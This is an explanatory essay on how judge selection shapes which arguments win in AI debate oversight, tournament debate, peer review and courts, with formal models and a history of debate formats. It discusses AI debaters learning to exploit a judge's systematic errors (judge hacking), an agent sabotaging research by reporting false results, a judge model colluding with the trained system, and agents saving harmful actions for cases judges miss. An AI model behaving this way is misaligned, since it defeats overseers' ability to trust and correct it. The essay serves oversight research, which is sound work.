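# How the choice of judges affects which arguments win in debate, peer review, courts and AI oversight

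## What an oversight game is and who can judge it

An oversight game is a procedure in which one or more arguers, often AI systems, try to win a judge's verdict, and somebody then uses that verdict to train, approve or correct them. AI developers are interested in these games because they increasingly have to supervise systems on work that the supervisors could not do or check unaided. The judge may be one person, a group of people or another AI model. Debate tournaments, scientific journals and courts have run similar contests for much longer, with very different judges. The choice of judge affects which arguments win, and it is an open question whether subject experts, veterans of the game or ordinary people are most easily persuaded for reasons that have little to do with truth.

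Suppose someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew has to decide what US policy toward supersonic aviation was in the 1970s. One AI system argues that the government was only paying for exploratory research, while another argues, correctly, that it was restricting an existing market. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged exchanges like this one on ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of the same model each defended one answer over three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge then chose between the answers. Anyone with a search engine could settle the airliner question, but it stands in for questions whose answers nobody can look up.

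Debate is an oversight game in which two arguers defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. It is usually compared with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single arguer, the consultant, defends one answer, which may be false, and in most versions the judge can ask it questions. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, because the model has to defend answers it would not endorse. They prefer an "open" consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer.

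Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward, so when a judge's verdict is the reward, the model moves toward whatever that particular judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one model solves a math problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on who wins. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Over many problems, the models can learn to exploit any systematic error, meaning a mistake that the judge keeps making in the same direction. Judge hacking means that a trained model wins more verdicts in this way without becoming more correct. Some mistakes also do more harm than others because, as Elasky and colleagues note, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed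 reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training AI systems on debates. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

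"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement raises something the judge had not considered, and the exchange stops when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments rather than covering every consideration. If both players are strong, the path they chose is evidence about the paths they avoided.

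All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the human is replaced by a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. Alone, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies evidence *x* for *H* to check, the pair can answer questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", where *q* is the question. This is the class NP. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts". With polynomially many alternating turns,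 optimal play reaches PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. So a weak judge could, in principle, oversee far stronger arguers.

However, the theorem lets one choose a suitable *H* for each problem, while human judges have to use the judgment they already have. The paper's only formal experiment shows why this matters. The judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. But the classifier's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, while the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, so the liar still found this judge's weaknesses despite losing most games. The paper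 suggests the clustering may be an artifact of a rule that only nonzero pixels could be shown.

Irving and colleagues list "maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear" among their reasons to worry, and Irving and Askell (2019) devote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* to the human judge. They suggest that debate helps a good enough judge reach better answers than they could alone, but amplifies the biases of a judge below some threshold. They call the threshold "only intuition" and say nobody knows which side of it people are on.

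Irving and Askell suggested testing this without any AI, by having two human experts debate in front of a layperson, with one of them assigned to lie about a question whose answer the experimenters know. In an early informal trial on theoretical computer science, the layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate the judge could interrupt with questions, and every judge got it right. Two informal debates prove very little, but more honesty or expertise from the debater would not obviously have fixed the problem in the first one. Because people who are bad at lying, or dislike it, make any judge look good, Irving and Askell also said such experiments should measure how judges do against debaters at their best.

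### What "expert" can mean

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", comparable to the amateur forecasters who beat many professionals at predicting world events. They warned that knowing a field well and judging debates well may be separate abilities. The word "expert" covers at least four separate properties of a judge or a judging population (the group from which judges come, with its shared knowledge, habits and incentives).

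One kind of expertise a judge can have is knowledge of the subject. A virologist who judges a debate about the origin of an outbreak is a subject expert, but may never have watched a formal debate and may not know how a practiced arguer makes a weak case look strong.

An insider judge has played, coached or competed in the same game, with or without special knowledge of the subject. In a statement for tournament competitors collected in *Judge Philosophies*, one former University of Oregon debater reports eight years of competition and promises to set personal opinions aside and decide "based off of how you've told me to vote". This is a respectable ideal of fairness, but it means that a false claim may stand if the opponent doesn't contest it. A lay judge has neither special knowledge of the subject nor experience of the game.

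Judges also differ in how much they depend on the contestants, which is determined by who recruits them, who rates them, and who can strike them from the list. A parent with no debating background is a lay judge, but in a pool where coaches grade every judge, the parent still needs the contestants' approval to get good rounds. A judging community is insular when past contestants make up most of the pool and the judges answer mainly to current ones. Insiders need not be insular in this sense, since an organizer could hire retired debaters and let nobody rate them.

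Number and diversity are properties of a panel rather than of a single judge. A jury of twelve strangers may have plenty of both without any expertise. A panel can also have several judges without diversity, as did some that Carro and colleagues tested, which consisted of three or seven copies of one language model. Adding judges helps cancel errors that differ from judge to judge, but does much less to correct an error they all share.

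The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* also distinguishes knowing from judging. It assumes that the model knows more about the task than its human raters do, and that people without expertise can still judge how far to trust a human expert from surface features such as tone and confidence. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. If they do, a model in training might learn to fake them.

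### Two measures

Comparing populations of judges requires separating two quantities. The truth advantage is how much more often the correct side wins than the incorrect side when both argue equally well. The presentation effect is the change in win rate caused by wording, length, order or manner when the evidence stays the same. A clean way to measure both is to run each debate three times, with different judges each time: once unaltered, once with a manipulation such as jargon added to the correct side, and once with it added to the incorrect side. The figures below are invented.

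| Judges | Correct side wins, plain | Correct side wins, jargon on correct side | Correct side wins, jargon on incorrect side | Truth advantage (plain) | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 75% | 65% | 40 points | 5 points |
| Q | 70% | 85% | 55% | 40 points | 15 points |
| R | 55% | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 5 points |
| S | 70% | 60% | 60% | 40 points | 0 points |

The truth advantage is the correct side's win rate minus the incorrect side's, so 70 minus 30 for P. The presentation effect is half the gap between the two jargon columns. Judges who are hard to manipulate can still be a poor choice. Judges Q are three times as easy to sway as judges R, but the incorrect side does better with jargon in front of R, where it wins half the time, because R had so little truth advantage to begin with.

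Row S shows why an experiment should manipulate both sides. Jargon confuses these judges without drawing them to the side that uses it, and the truth advantage drops from 40 points to 20 whenever either side uses it. If only the liar were given jargon, the correct side would fall from 70% to 60%, and the experimenters might well conclude that the judges find jargon persuasive.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used this two-sided design on AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. Their statistical model gives the shift toward the manipulated side as

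Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where α is the log-odds that a judge picks side A when neither side is manipulated, β is how far the manipulation moves those log-odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. This is the same half-gap as in the table, computed for side A, which argued for the real culprit in half of the stories. The estimate was 8.6 percentage points, for manipulations that the researchers had already screened for their power to move at least one AI judge. One of the four manipulations, extra length, also brought in an additional supporting reason, so it is not a pure case of presentation.

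Both measures depend on the debaters and the questions as well as the judges. The condition that both sides argue equally well is hard to guarantee, and a truth advantage of 40 points may be due to discerning judges, clumsy liars or easy questions. Comparisons between populations of judges are safest when everyone judges the same debates.

### Tournaments, journals and courts

In competitive debate, judges range from first-time volunteers to recent champions. NCFCA's *Debate Judge Prep Information* prepares that league's volunteers with an orientation video. Organizers usually assign the judges, but contestants may have a say. *Mutual Preference Judging*, from another league, FGCCFL, sets out a pilot for 2024–25 in which teams, through their coaches, rate judges A, B, C or Strike, with at least half of the pool rated A and at most a tenth struck. The system favors judges whom both sides rate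 equally, so it will choose one with two Cs over one with an A and a B. Judges therefore get feedback on how much contestants like them but none on whether their decisions were right, because the motions have no known answer. Debaters are also assigned their sides, whereas in the AI proposal both agents choose what to defend and may even agree. Irving and colleagues also note that a competitive debater loses ground by leaving an argument unanswered, while their agents need to expose only one flaw.

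Peer review looks more like consultancy. The authors argue for their own paper, the reviewers ask questions and raise objections, and usually nobody has the job of arguing the other side. Editors pick the reviewers, mostly from researchers who publish on related subjects, and some journals let authors suggest or exclude names. Reviewers who know the subject therefore tend to have experience of peer review too, which makes the effects of knowledge and experience hard to separate. Reviewers may see one another's reports and the editor's decision, so they can learn whether they agreed with colleagues. They can learn whether the paper was correct only later, if someone tries to replicate it or build on it. An AI developer can slip questions with known answers into the judges' queue and score their responses, which editors mostly can't do.

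Courts use professional judges, juries or both. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) explains that jury selection in the United States starts with a random draw from eligible citizens. The judge can dismiss any number of them for cause, and everywhere except Arizona each party may then strike some of the rest without having to show cause. Lawyers sometimes hire consultants to advise on whom to strike, though *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes the evidence that this helps as limited and mixed. The contestants therefore shape the jury, but jurors do not need their goodwill afterwards. Jurors seldom find out whether they were right. Professional judges get feedback from appeals, which mostly concern errors of law. Courts are in some ways the closest analogy to AI debate, since expert witnesses explain technical matters to non-experts, and Irving and colleagues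 thought that knowing when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing AI debates. But a verdict must also apply the law. A jury that thinks the defendant probably did it should still acquit if the prosecution has not met the standard of proof, so acquitting a guilty person can be the correct verdict.

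## Formal models of how arguers adapt to their judges

A population of judges that starts out better at finding the truth can end up worse once arguers have learned what it likes. An invented model shows how. Suppose that

P(honest side wins) = σ(a − b·g)

where σ again turns log-odds into a probability. The number a is the population's truth advantage, here measured in log-odds, so the honest side wins half the time if a is zero. The judges also like certain features that have nothing to do with truth, such as fluency or familiar jargon. The dishonest side's lead in those features is g, and b is how strongly the judges respond to it. Let lay judges have a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, and let insiders have a = 1.2 and b = 1.5.

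| Dishonest side's lead (g) | Honest side wins, lay judges | Honest side wins, insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 43% |
| 2 | 35% | 14% |

Insider judges are much better than lay judges when the lead is zero, but worse once it passes 0.8. Insiders also give arguers more reason to adapt, because raising the lead from zero to 0.1 gains the dishonest side 2.8 percentage points in front of insiders and only 1.2 in front of lay judges.

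The result depends on the numbers, and real insiders may not be more sensitive than lay judges. If both groups had b = 0.5, the insiders would stay ahead at every g. If the insiders had b = 1, they would stay ahead until g = 1.6, and by then the honest side would win only 40% of the time in front of either group. The honest side can adapt too, and because g is the dishonest side's lead, it stays at zero if both sides polish their arguments equally. It grows when honesty limits how persuasive an arguer can be, for example because an honest arguer has to admit doubts while a liar can sound certain.

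An experiment with unpracticed arguers measures little more than a. To estimate b, researchers have to vary g while holding the evidence fixed. They should include larger leads than today's arguers achieve, because the formula may break down if judges grow suspicious of extreme polish. To learn how large g gets in practice, they can let arguers practice against one population of judges for several rounds, on questions with known answers, and show each round's debates to a second population that the arguers have never faced. If the honest side's win rate falls with the first population but not with the second, the arguers have probably learned the first group's tastes. If it falls with both, they may have found a weakness that both groups share, or they may have become better liars.

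### When competition rescues a naive judge

The logistic model assumes a lead for the dishonest side but doesn't explain it. Economists who study persuasion ask what self-interested parties would choose to reveal, and what the judge should conclude from what they reveal. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information.

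A seller may be able to prove that a product meets one safety standard while keeping quiet about a stricter one that it fails. A skeptical buyer who knows what standards exist will treat silence as failure, so sellers of the best products disclose everything. Sellers of the next-best products would then look worse than they are if they kept quiet, so they disclose too, and so on down to the worst. A naive buyer, who takes each report at face value, needs competition to bring out this information, but the skeptical buyer does not.

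If a rival holds the same facts and wants the opposite decision, a selective account can't last, even when the buyer never wonders why a party is telling them something. If the buyer is heading for a decision that the full facts would not support, one of the two parties would gain by revealing the missing facts. Botelho (2001) sums up the result in *Strategic behavior at trial*: if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even an unsophisticated decision-maker reaches the decision that full information would support. Milgrom and Roberts find that when interests are not sufficiently opposed, competition is not generally enough to lead an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge to that decision.

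This is encouraging for lay judges, but the judge in the model is naive only about the parties' motives. The parties can omit facts but cannot lie, because the judge can verify whatever they report. AI debaters can invent facts, and a lay judge often can't check them. The judge in the model also knows what follows from the facts once they have all been reported, which a non-virologist judging a dispute about virology does not. Finally, the model assumes that at least one party holds each fact that matters and can produce it. Two copies of one language model are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge, so if one lacks a fact, the other may be unable to supply it.

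Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, later modeled a jury that is biased as well as naive. The jury starts with a prejudice and mistakes selected evidence for a random sample, but it still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

A simplified version shows why. Let the truth be the probability p that a coin lands heads. The plaintiff pays for flips and reports only heads, while the defendant pays the same price per flip and reports only tails. The jury's prejudice works like some extra heads or tails that were on the table before the trial began. If H and T are the totals including those extras, the jury estimates p as H/(H + T). One more head raises the estimate by about T/(H + T)², and one more tail lowers it by about H/(H + T)². A head costs the plaintiff 1/p flips on average, and a tail costs the defendant 1/(1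 − p). Each side stops when the next item costs as much as it is worth, so

T/H = (1 − p)/p

and the jury's estimate comes out at exactly p. The side that the jury favored at the start has simply bought less evidence.

Competition does not remove every kind of bias, though. Suppose the jury counts each head twice. The litigants' incentives then change in the same proportion, so they produce heads and tails in the same ratio as before, and the double counting fully biases the verdict. If the true figure is 60%, the jury arrives at 75%. Botelho credits this kind of objection to Farmer and Pecorino. In *Does jury bias matter?* (2000), they found that multiplicative bias survives the contest and that adversarial evidence can even make it worse. They also point out that parties decide whether to go to trial, and that strong jury priors lower the quality of the cases filed.

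The difference between prejudice and bias matters when choosing judges. A subject expert may expect the orthodox theory to be right, but opponents can, in principle, outweigh that prejudice with evidence. If an insider gives double credit to arguments in a familiar format, more evidence in the same formats will not fix the bias. This bias is closer than the expert's prejudice to b in the logistic model.

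A trial's outcome can be biased even when the judge is fair, if one side can search for evidence more cheaply than the other. *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998) models two parties who search for evidence to present to a court that treats their submissions evenhandedly. In an example where the evidence is coin flips, if the defendant's flips cost half as much as the plaintiff's, a fair coin looks to the jury like one that lands heads a third of the time. The equivalent worry for AI debate is that a misleading argument may take less effort to produce than its refutation.

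*Adversarial Decision Making* also considers parties who agree on the evidence but dispute its interpretation. If the court can't tell perfectly which interpretation is more likely, each party faces a trade-off: a more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. Here too the court's decisions are biased. Real people may be more honest than such models suggest, however. In an experiment reported in *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), competing experts made statements to jurors and told the truth more often than game theory predicted.

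### Speaking to two audiences

In all these models the arguer faces one judge, or several who want the same thing. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines how a second listener changes what a speaker can credibly say. It assumes that making a claim has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and that nobody can verify the claim, whereas Milgrom and Roberts assume that claims can be verified.

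A speaker knows which of two states the world is in. Each of two listeners, Q and R, picks an action and wants it to fit the true state. The speaker's gain from being honest with Q, compared with having Q believe a lie, is v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2. With R, the gains are w₁ and w₂. In private, Q can believe the speaker only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, since otherwise the speaker would lie in at least one state. The same goes for R with w₁ and w₂. In public, both listeners hear the same message, so only the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ matter. The payoffs below are invented.

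| v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums in public | Where the speaker is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | With Q in private, and with both in public |
| 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Only in public |
| 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 | Only with Q in private |
| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | Nowhere |

The second row could describe a politician who wants to seem liberal to liberals and conservative to conservatives. Neither group should believe a private assurance, but a public statement that pleases one group loses votes in the other, which can make it credible. In the third row, a speaker who would have been honest with one listener stops being honest when another is present. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, which may be less frank if its subject will read it.

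In this model, adding an expert judge alongside a lay judge does not keep a debater honest. The debater wants both judges to vote for its answer whether the answer is right (state 1) or wrong (state 2), so its payoffs look like the last row. A second audience helps only if it tempts the speaker to lie in the opposite direction. Two judges casting the same kind of vote don't create that temptation, but an oversight game could be designed to do so, for instance by having one judge reward a claim that the other penalizes.

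The model also assumes that listeners know the speaker's payoffs and reason correctly about them. In the last row, they would ignore the speaker completely, but real judges often believe people who have strong incentives to mislead them. The model includes no evidence, so it leaves out the most obvious benefit of an expert in the audience, who might recognize a false statement.

### A judge who can hear only two arguments

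A judge's attention is limited even when nobody can lie. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagined a question with five equally important aspects, each supporting one of two sides. The right answer is the side that at least three aspects support. Both debaters know all five, and each can reveal only true facts in its own favor. The judge has time for two arguments and wants a rule that gives the wrong answer in the fewest of the 32 possible states.

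Suppose only debater 1 speaks and wins by showing any two favorable aspects. The judge is then wrong in all ten states where debater 1 has exactly two. A better rule demands that both come from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or that they be 4 and 5, and this cuts the mistakes to four. If the two debaters speak simultaneously with one argument each, the best possible rule makes five mistakes. If debater 2 speaks after hearing debater 1, the minimum is three. One rule that achieves it lists which replies count:

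| Debater 1 raises aspect | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A judge who only counted arguments would find nearly every debate tied at one argument each. This judge learns more because the required reply depends on the opening. If debater 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the judge infers that debater 2 didn't have aspect 2. The rule looks arbitrary because all five aspects are equally informative, yet neither 1 nor 3 is a winning reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule in their setting has this oddity.

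People seem to use a rough version of this rule. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students which city's improving schools would best counter evidence that education had declined in Bangkok. Half chose Manila, and none of the other three options, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, got more than 21%. When the opening example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Favoring the nearest city can make sense even though the evidence from each city was equally strong, because judges who expect the nearest reply can learn something from its absence.

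The best rule is hard to put into words, so real judges may be unable to follow it. If the judge can only distinguish "Far East" cities from the rest, and requires a reply from the same group, the two-sided debate produces seven mistakes, while hearing a single speaker with the same two groups produces four. So debate works better than a single speaker when the judge can follow the optimal rule, but worse when the judge is restricted to simple categories.

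This may give insiders an advantage, since a shared convention about which replies count can carry information. Competitive debaters, for example, treat an unanswered argument as conceded. But silence is informative in the model only because debaters know every fact and cannot make any up. If a debater can make up many claims, the opponent may leave some unanswered just because time ran out.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate format in which the right side always wins. Debater 1 names three of the five aspects that it claims support its side, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of them does not. Debater 1 can name three true ones only if its side is right. Otherwise it has to include a false one, and the judge only needs to check that aspect. This is close to the hope behind AI debate, but it relies on the judge checking correctly. Suppose the judge always reads aspect 4 as supporting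 debater 1. If all 32 possible states are equally likely, the judge misreads only a tenth of aspects, since the error affects one aspect in five and that aspect supports debater 2 half the time. But debater 1 can now win with any two of the other aspects plus a false claim about aspect 4, which produces wrong verdicts in six of the 32 states, or 19%.

### Which errors a debate protocol can tolerate

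Theorists of AI debate describe the human judge as an oracle, H, whose answers to a question vary somewhat at random because people are inconsistent. A large computation, M, repeatedly splits a hard question into smaller ones until the pieces, called leaves, are simple enough for H to answer. Running all of M would be impractical, so the debaters argue about which branch to follow, and the judge answers only the leaf at its end.

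Random errors are relatively harmless here, because M can ask the same question repeatedly or ask different people. If the designers know which questions produce errors, they can keep debates away from them. Systematic errors are harder to handle when the designers don't know where they occur, but a protocol can tolerate some of them if the designers assume a limit on how common they are.

Suppose the judge, H, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob attacks it. Bob can also choose a rule for rejecting the judge's answers and replace each rejected answer with whatever he likes, provided that the rule applies to at most a fraction ε of questions from μ. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives every set of errors of that size. A claim supported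 by three independent experiments might pass, but a true claim that depends on one observation may fail because Bob can replace the judge's answer about that observation. In training, rejecting a true claim like this usually does less harm than rewarding a false one.

Bob's rule would be much too long to write down, so the protocol uses a frozen copy of Bob instead. The protocol queries the copy on each question separately, resetting it each time, and uses random questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't reject too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which may not be feasible.

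Choosing μ is harder. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. Out of a million such questions, it gets ten thousand wrong, and trained debaters might steer every debate toward those. The protocol would then offer no protection, even though the error rate on ordinary questions would still be 1%. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. They can observe those questions, but they still have to establish that the judge answers them well, and further training can change what the debaters ask. A judging population's scores on an ordinary exam are therefore a poor guide to how it will do here, for the same reason that a is a poor guide to the honest side's win rate when g is large.

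The opposite danger is that Bob might be able to reject every answer that matters to a dispute, because the questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny share of all possible questions. Alice could then never prove anything. It is also unclear how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Developers could compare quick judgments with those of larger, better-informed teams that take more time. They could also raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, but this would base the safety margin on what the system can tolerate, and the margin might not cover the judge's real errors.

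### What the debate safety case needs from its judge

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system should be safe in its intended setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The case has four main claims: training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, an agent near equilibrium is usually correct, further training during deployment keeps it that way, and the setting can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

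The second claim depends most directly on the judge. In this sketch, a model that simulates human judgment decides most debates, so Buhl and colleagues need to limit both the systematic error in the humans' judgments and the model's systematic departures from those judgments. To test the humans, they suggest trial debates in fields such as math, where the answers can be checked. Performance there may not carry over to fields without checkable answers, where researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how much systematic error is too much. Their main concern about the judge model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

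Even if every leaf has a competent judge, a debater could reach a false conclusion through steps that each look valid, by using a word in different senses in different parts of the argument. Someone who sees only the leaves may never notice. Cross-examination, in which debaters have to answer consistently across the argument, can catch this. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues use as their example, does not catch it. In that protocol, one model proposes subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them.

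Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They restrict it to AI research questions partly because they expect less moral and emotional bias there, though they still anticipate reasoning failures. The possible improvements they mention include better tools and "finding the right number and type of judges", but they don't say which type is right.

The judge matters for the other claims too. To support the first claim, developers must show that the debaters have not avoided strategies that would earn them more reward. Buhl and colleagues note that showing this helps much less if the reward is unreliable, and in the logistic model a more thorough search could mean a larger g. The third claim relies on retraining with the same reward, so it has the same blind spots. For the fourth, they assume that the agent may save its harmful actions for the cases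 the judge cannot catch, and that every such error does as much damage as possible. The sketch is therefore limited to settings where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster, and even there Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

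## How competitive debate changed as its judges changed

Since the 1970s, American debate coaches have several times left a format that had become too fast and technical for outsiders and started a more accessible one, but the new format also became fast and full of jargon. This resembles the logistic model, in which arguers who keep facing one population of judges get better at whatever that population likes, though nobody planned it as an experiment. One can learn a good deal from this history about how judges and contestants shape each other's tastes, but much less about accuracy, because debate motions have no known answers.

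### New formats and their judges

The National Debate Tournament (NDT) is a championship for college policy debate, in which teams of two argue over what the government should do. The US Military Academy hosted the first one in 1947 (*NDT Alumni News*, 2023). Policy debaters argue one topic all year, so they can build up large files of quoted evidence. The tournament grew from 24 teams to 64 by 1971, according to *International Public Debate at a Critical Pedagogical Juncture* (Perez, 2023), a master's thesis on a later format. As the tournament grew, its organizers added qualifications for judges and elaborate procedures for assigning them, and policy debate came to rely on trained coaches and former debaters to judge.

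The American Forensic Association took over sponsorship of the National Debate Tournament in December 1966. Ziegelmueller, who was involved with the tournament for nearly forty years, recalls that arguments about it filled much of the association's annual business meetings for two decades. Ziegelmueller writes in *The National Debate Tournament* that by its fiftieth anniversary, people praised the tournament for teaching students to analyze policy and condemned it for elitism and rapid, aggressive speaking.

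In 1971, a small group of teams led by Jack Howe started what became the Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA). Simerly, in *Speak a new world!*, describes its aim as a balance between analysis, evidence and delivery. At first it attracted only programs that shared this aim. According to Alan Cirlin, who later helped found a rival format and is quoted by Perez, the NDT's smaller tournaments folded as programs left. He says the small programs that remained could no longer attend enough tournaments to fill a season, so they joined CEDA despite disagreeing with its philosophy, and brought their judges and NDT-trained debaters. CEDA outgrew the NDT in the 1980s, and much of the NDT community had crossed over by 1995. CEDA now describes itself as the main national association for policy debate and sets its yearly topic together with the NDT's committee.

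Cirlin thinks that CEDA's founders never forgot their objectives but lost control of the association. If he is right, a league's style depends on who competes and judges, and a founding document does little to protect it. His account also complicates the idea that lay judges keep debate slow and insiders make it fast. CEDA's first programs came largely from the NDT, so many of its first judges were presumably insiders who disliked speed.

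The National Parliamentary Debate Association, founded in 1993, was also intended for ordinary audiences at first, and its debates became more technical as it grew. Key (2014), another thesis writer whom Perez quotes, says critics were calling it an educational failure within 13 years, and estimates that a debate format stays useful for roughly twenty years. The estimate is based on three leagues and a critic's judgment of when each went wrong.

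College Lincoln-Douglas debate, which pits one speaker against another, has an explicit rule against excessive speed. The version in the University of Lynchburg's *Competitive Tournament Events* encourages judges to warn anyone who talks too fast. If the debater ignores the warning, the judge should strongly consider giving them a loss, even if they otherwise won the argument. The rule also reminds debaters that some judges have no traditional debate experience. But Perez lists rapid delivery as common in this format too. One judge in *Judge Philosophies* warns competitors that he probably can't handle speed as well as "more seasoned LD judges and coaches". The rule matters only if judges choose to enforce it, and judges who have learned to follow fast speech have less reason to.

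High schools followed a similar path. By 1999, critics of policy debate were citing the growth of Lincoln-Douglas debate in high schools as a sign that teachers were unhappy with policy debate. Public Forum, which was meant to be understandable to any adult, followed in 2002. LearnPF's student guide *Adapting to Judges* explains that lay judges are usually debaters' parents and often don't know the topic. Yet one coach in Perez's study lists Public Forum among the formats where technical language is now common, and the FGCCFL pilot lets Public Forum teams rate and strike judges, as policy teams do.

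The most deliberate attempt to build a format around lay judges was the International Public Debate Association (IPDA), which Cirlin, Jack Rogers and Trey Gibson launched in 1997. Under its constitution, judges should have "reasonable intelligence" and at least a ninth-grade education, and should come from as wide a range of backgrounds as possible. But the founders also changed many other rules. Debaters get a new topic each round by taking turns striking topics from a list of five, and they have thirty minutes to prepare. They can't bring printed evidence into the round. If IPDA debates are slower than policy debates, any of these rules could be the reason.

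Starting in 2014, several other speech associations added IPDA to their tournaments, and teams from faster formats joined. Rogers and Freeman (2022) complain that these teams brought rapid delivery, complicated jargon and a preference for expert judges. But the IPDA rules that Perez describes do not bar debate insiders from judging. Tournaments often use former debaters alongside faculty, friends and relatives, and some use students who have just been eliminated from the same competition.

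Outside judges are also hard to find. Martha (a pseudonym, like all the names in Perez's study), a coach with more than 25 years in IPDA, says a national tournament can't expect its host to find 74 local judges for a four-hour stretch on a Sunday after spring break. The organizers therefore use the judges that teams bring. Martha also points out that a lay judge who works all the way through a three-day national tournament is seasoned by the end, even if they never pick up the jargon. Cirlin's ideal of pulling people off the street for every round would prevent this, but organizers would have to find even more judges.

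This history has some weaknesses as evidence. Programs chose which format to join, so a format's style may be due to the people it attracted. Travel budgets and summer training camps also changed over the same decades, and some tournaments moved online. Critics wrote much of the record, and two of them, Cirlin and Rogers, had founded a competitor to the leagues they criticized.

Complaints about speed are also much older than any of these leagues. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) traces them to a 1918 article by Charles Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota, who objected to "rapid-fire, tense, and nervous delivery". Delivery that sounded rapid in 1918 might sound slow now, so later judges may well have made the problem worse, but they can't have been its original cause.

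### How a weak argument wins

Judges in policy debate keep a written record called the flow. Each speech gets a column, and the judge writes every answer next to the argument it answers. If an argument has no answer beside it at the end, the other side has "dropped" it. Many judges then treat the argument as true for that round, however doubtful it seems to them.

This gives debaters a strong reason to talk fast. Suppose a team answers any given argument 95% of the time and its misses are independent. It will drop at least one of ten arguments in 40% of rounds, and at least one of 26 in 74%, even if all the arguments are weak. David Cheshier, then director of debate at Georgia State University, wrote from experience in *For the Reunification of Forensics* (1999) that students who talk very fast gain more wins from arguments their opponents drop than they lose in the separate points that judges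 award for speaking.

An invented round shows how this works. The affirmative team wants the government to build high-speed rail, and argues that it will save 300 lives a year by taking people off the roads. In high-school policy debate, the negative team has two speeches in a row in the middle of the round, of eight and five minutes. The affirmative then has five minutes to answer everything. If the negative makes 26 arguments at thirty seconds each, the affirmative has less than twelve seconds for each reply. Part of the flow might look like this:

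| Negative's argument | Affirmative's answer | Status on the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Rail projects go far over budget | Several recent lines opened on budget | Disputed |
| Too few people will take the train | Similar routes attract plenty of passengers | Disputed |
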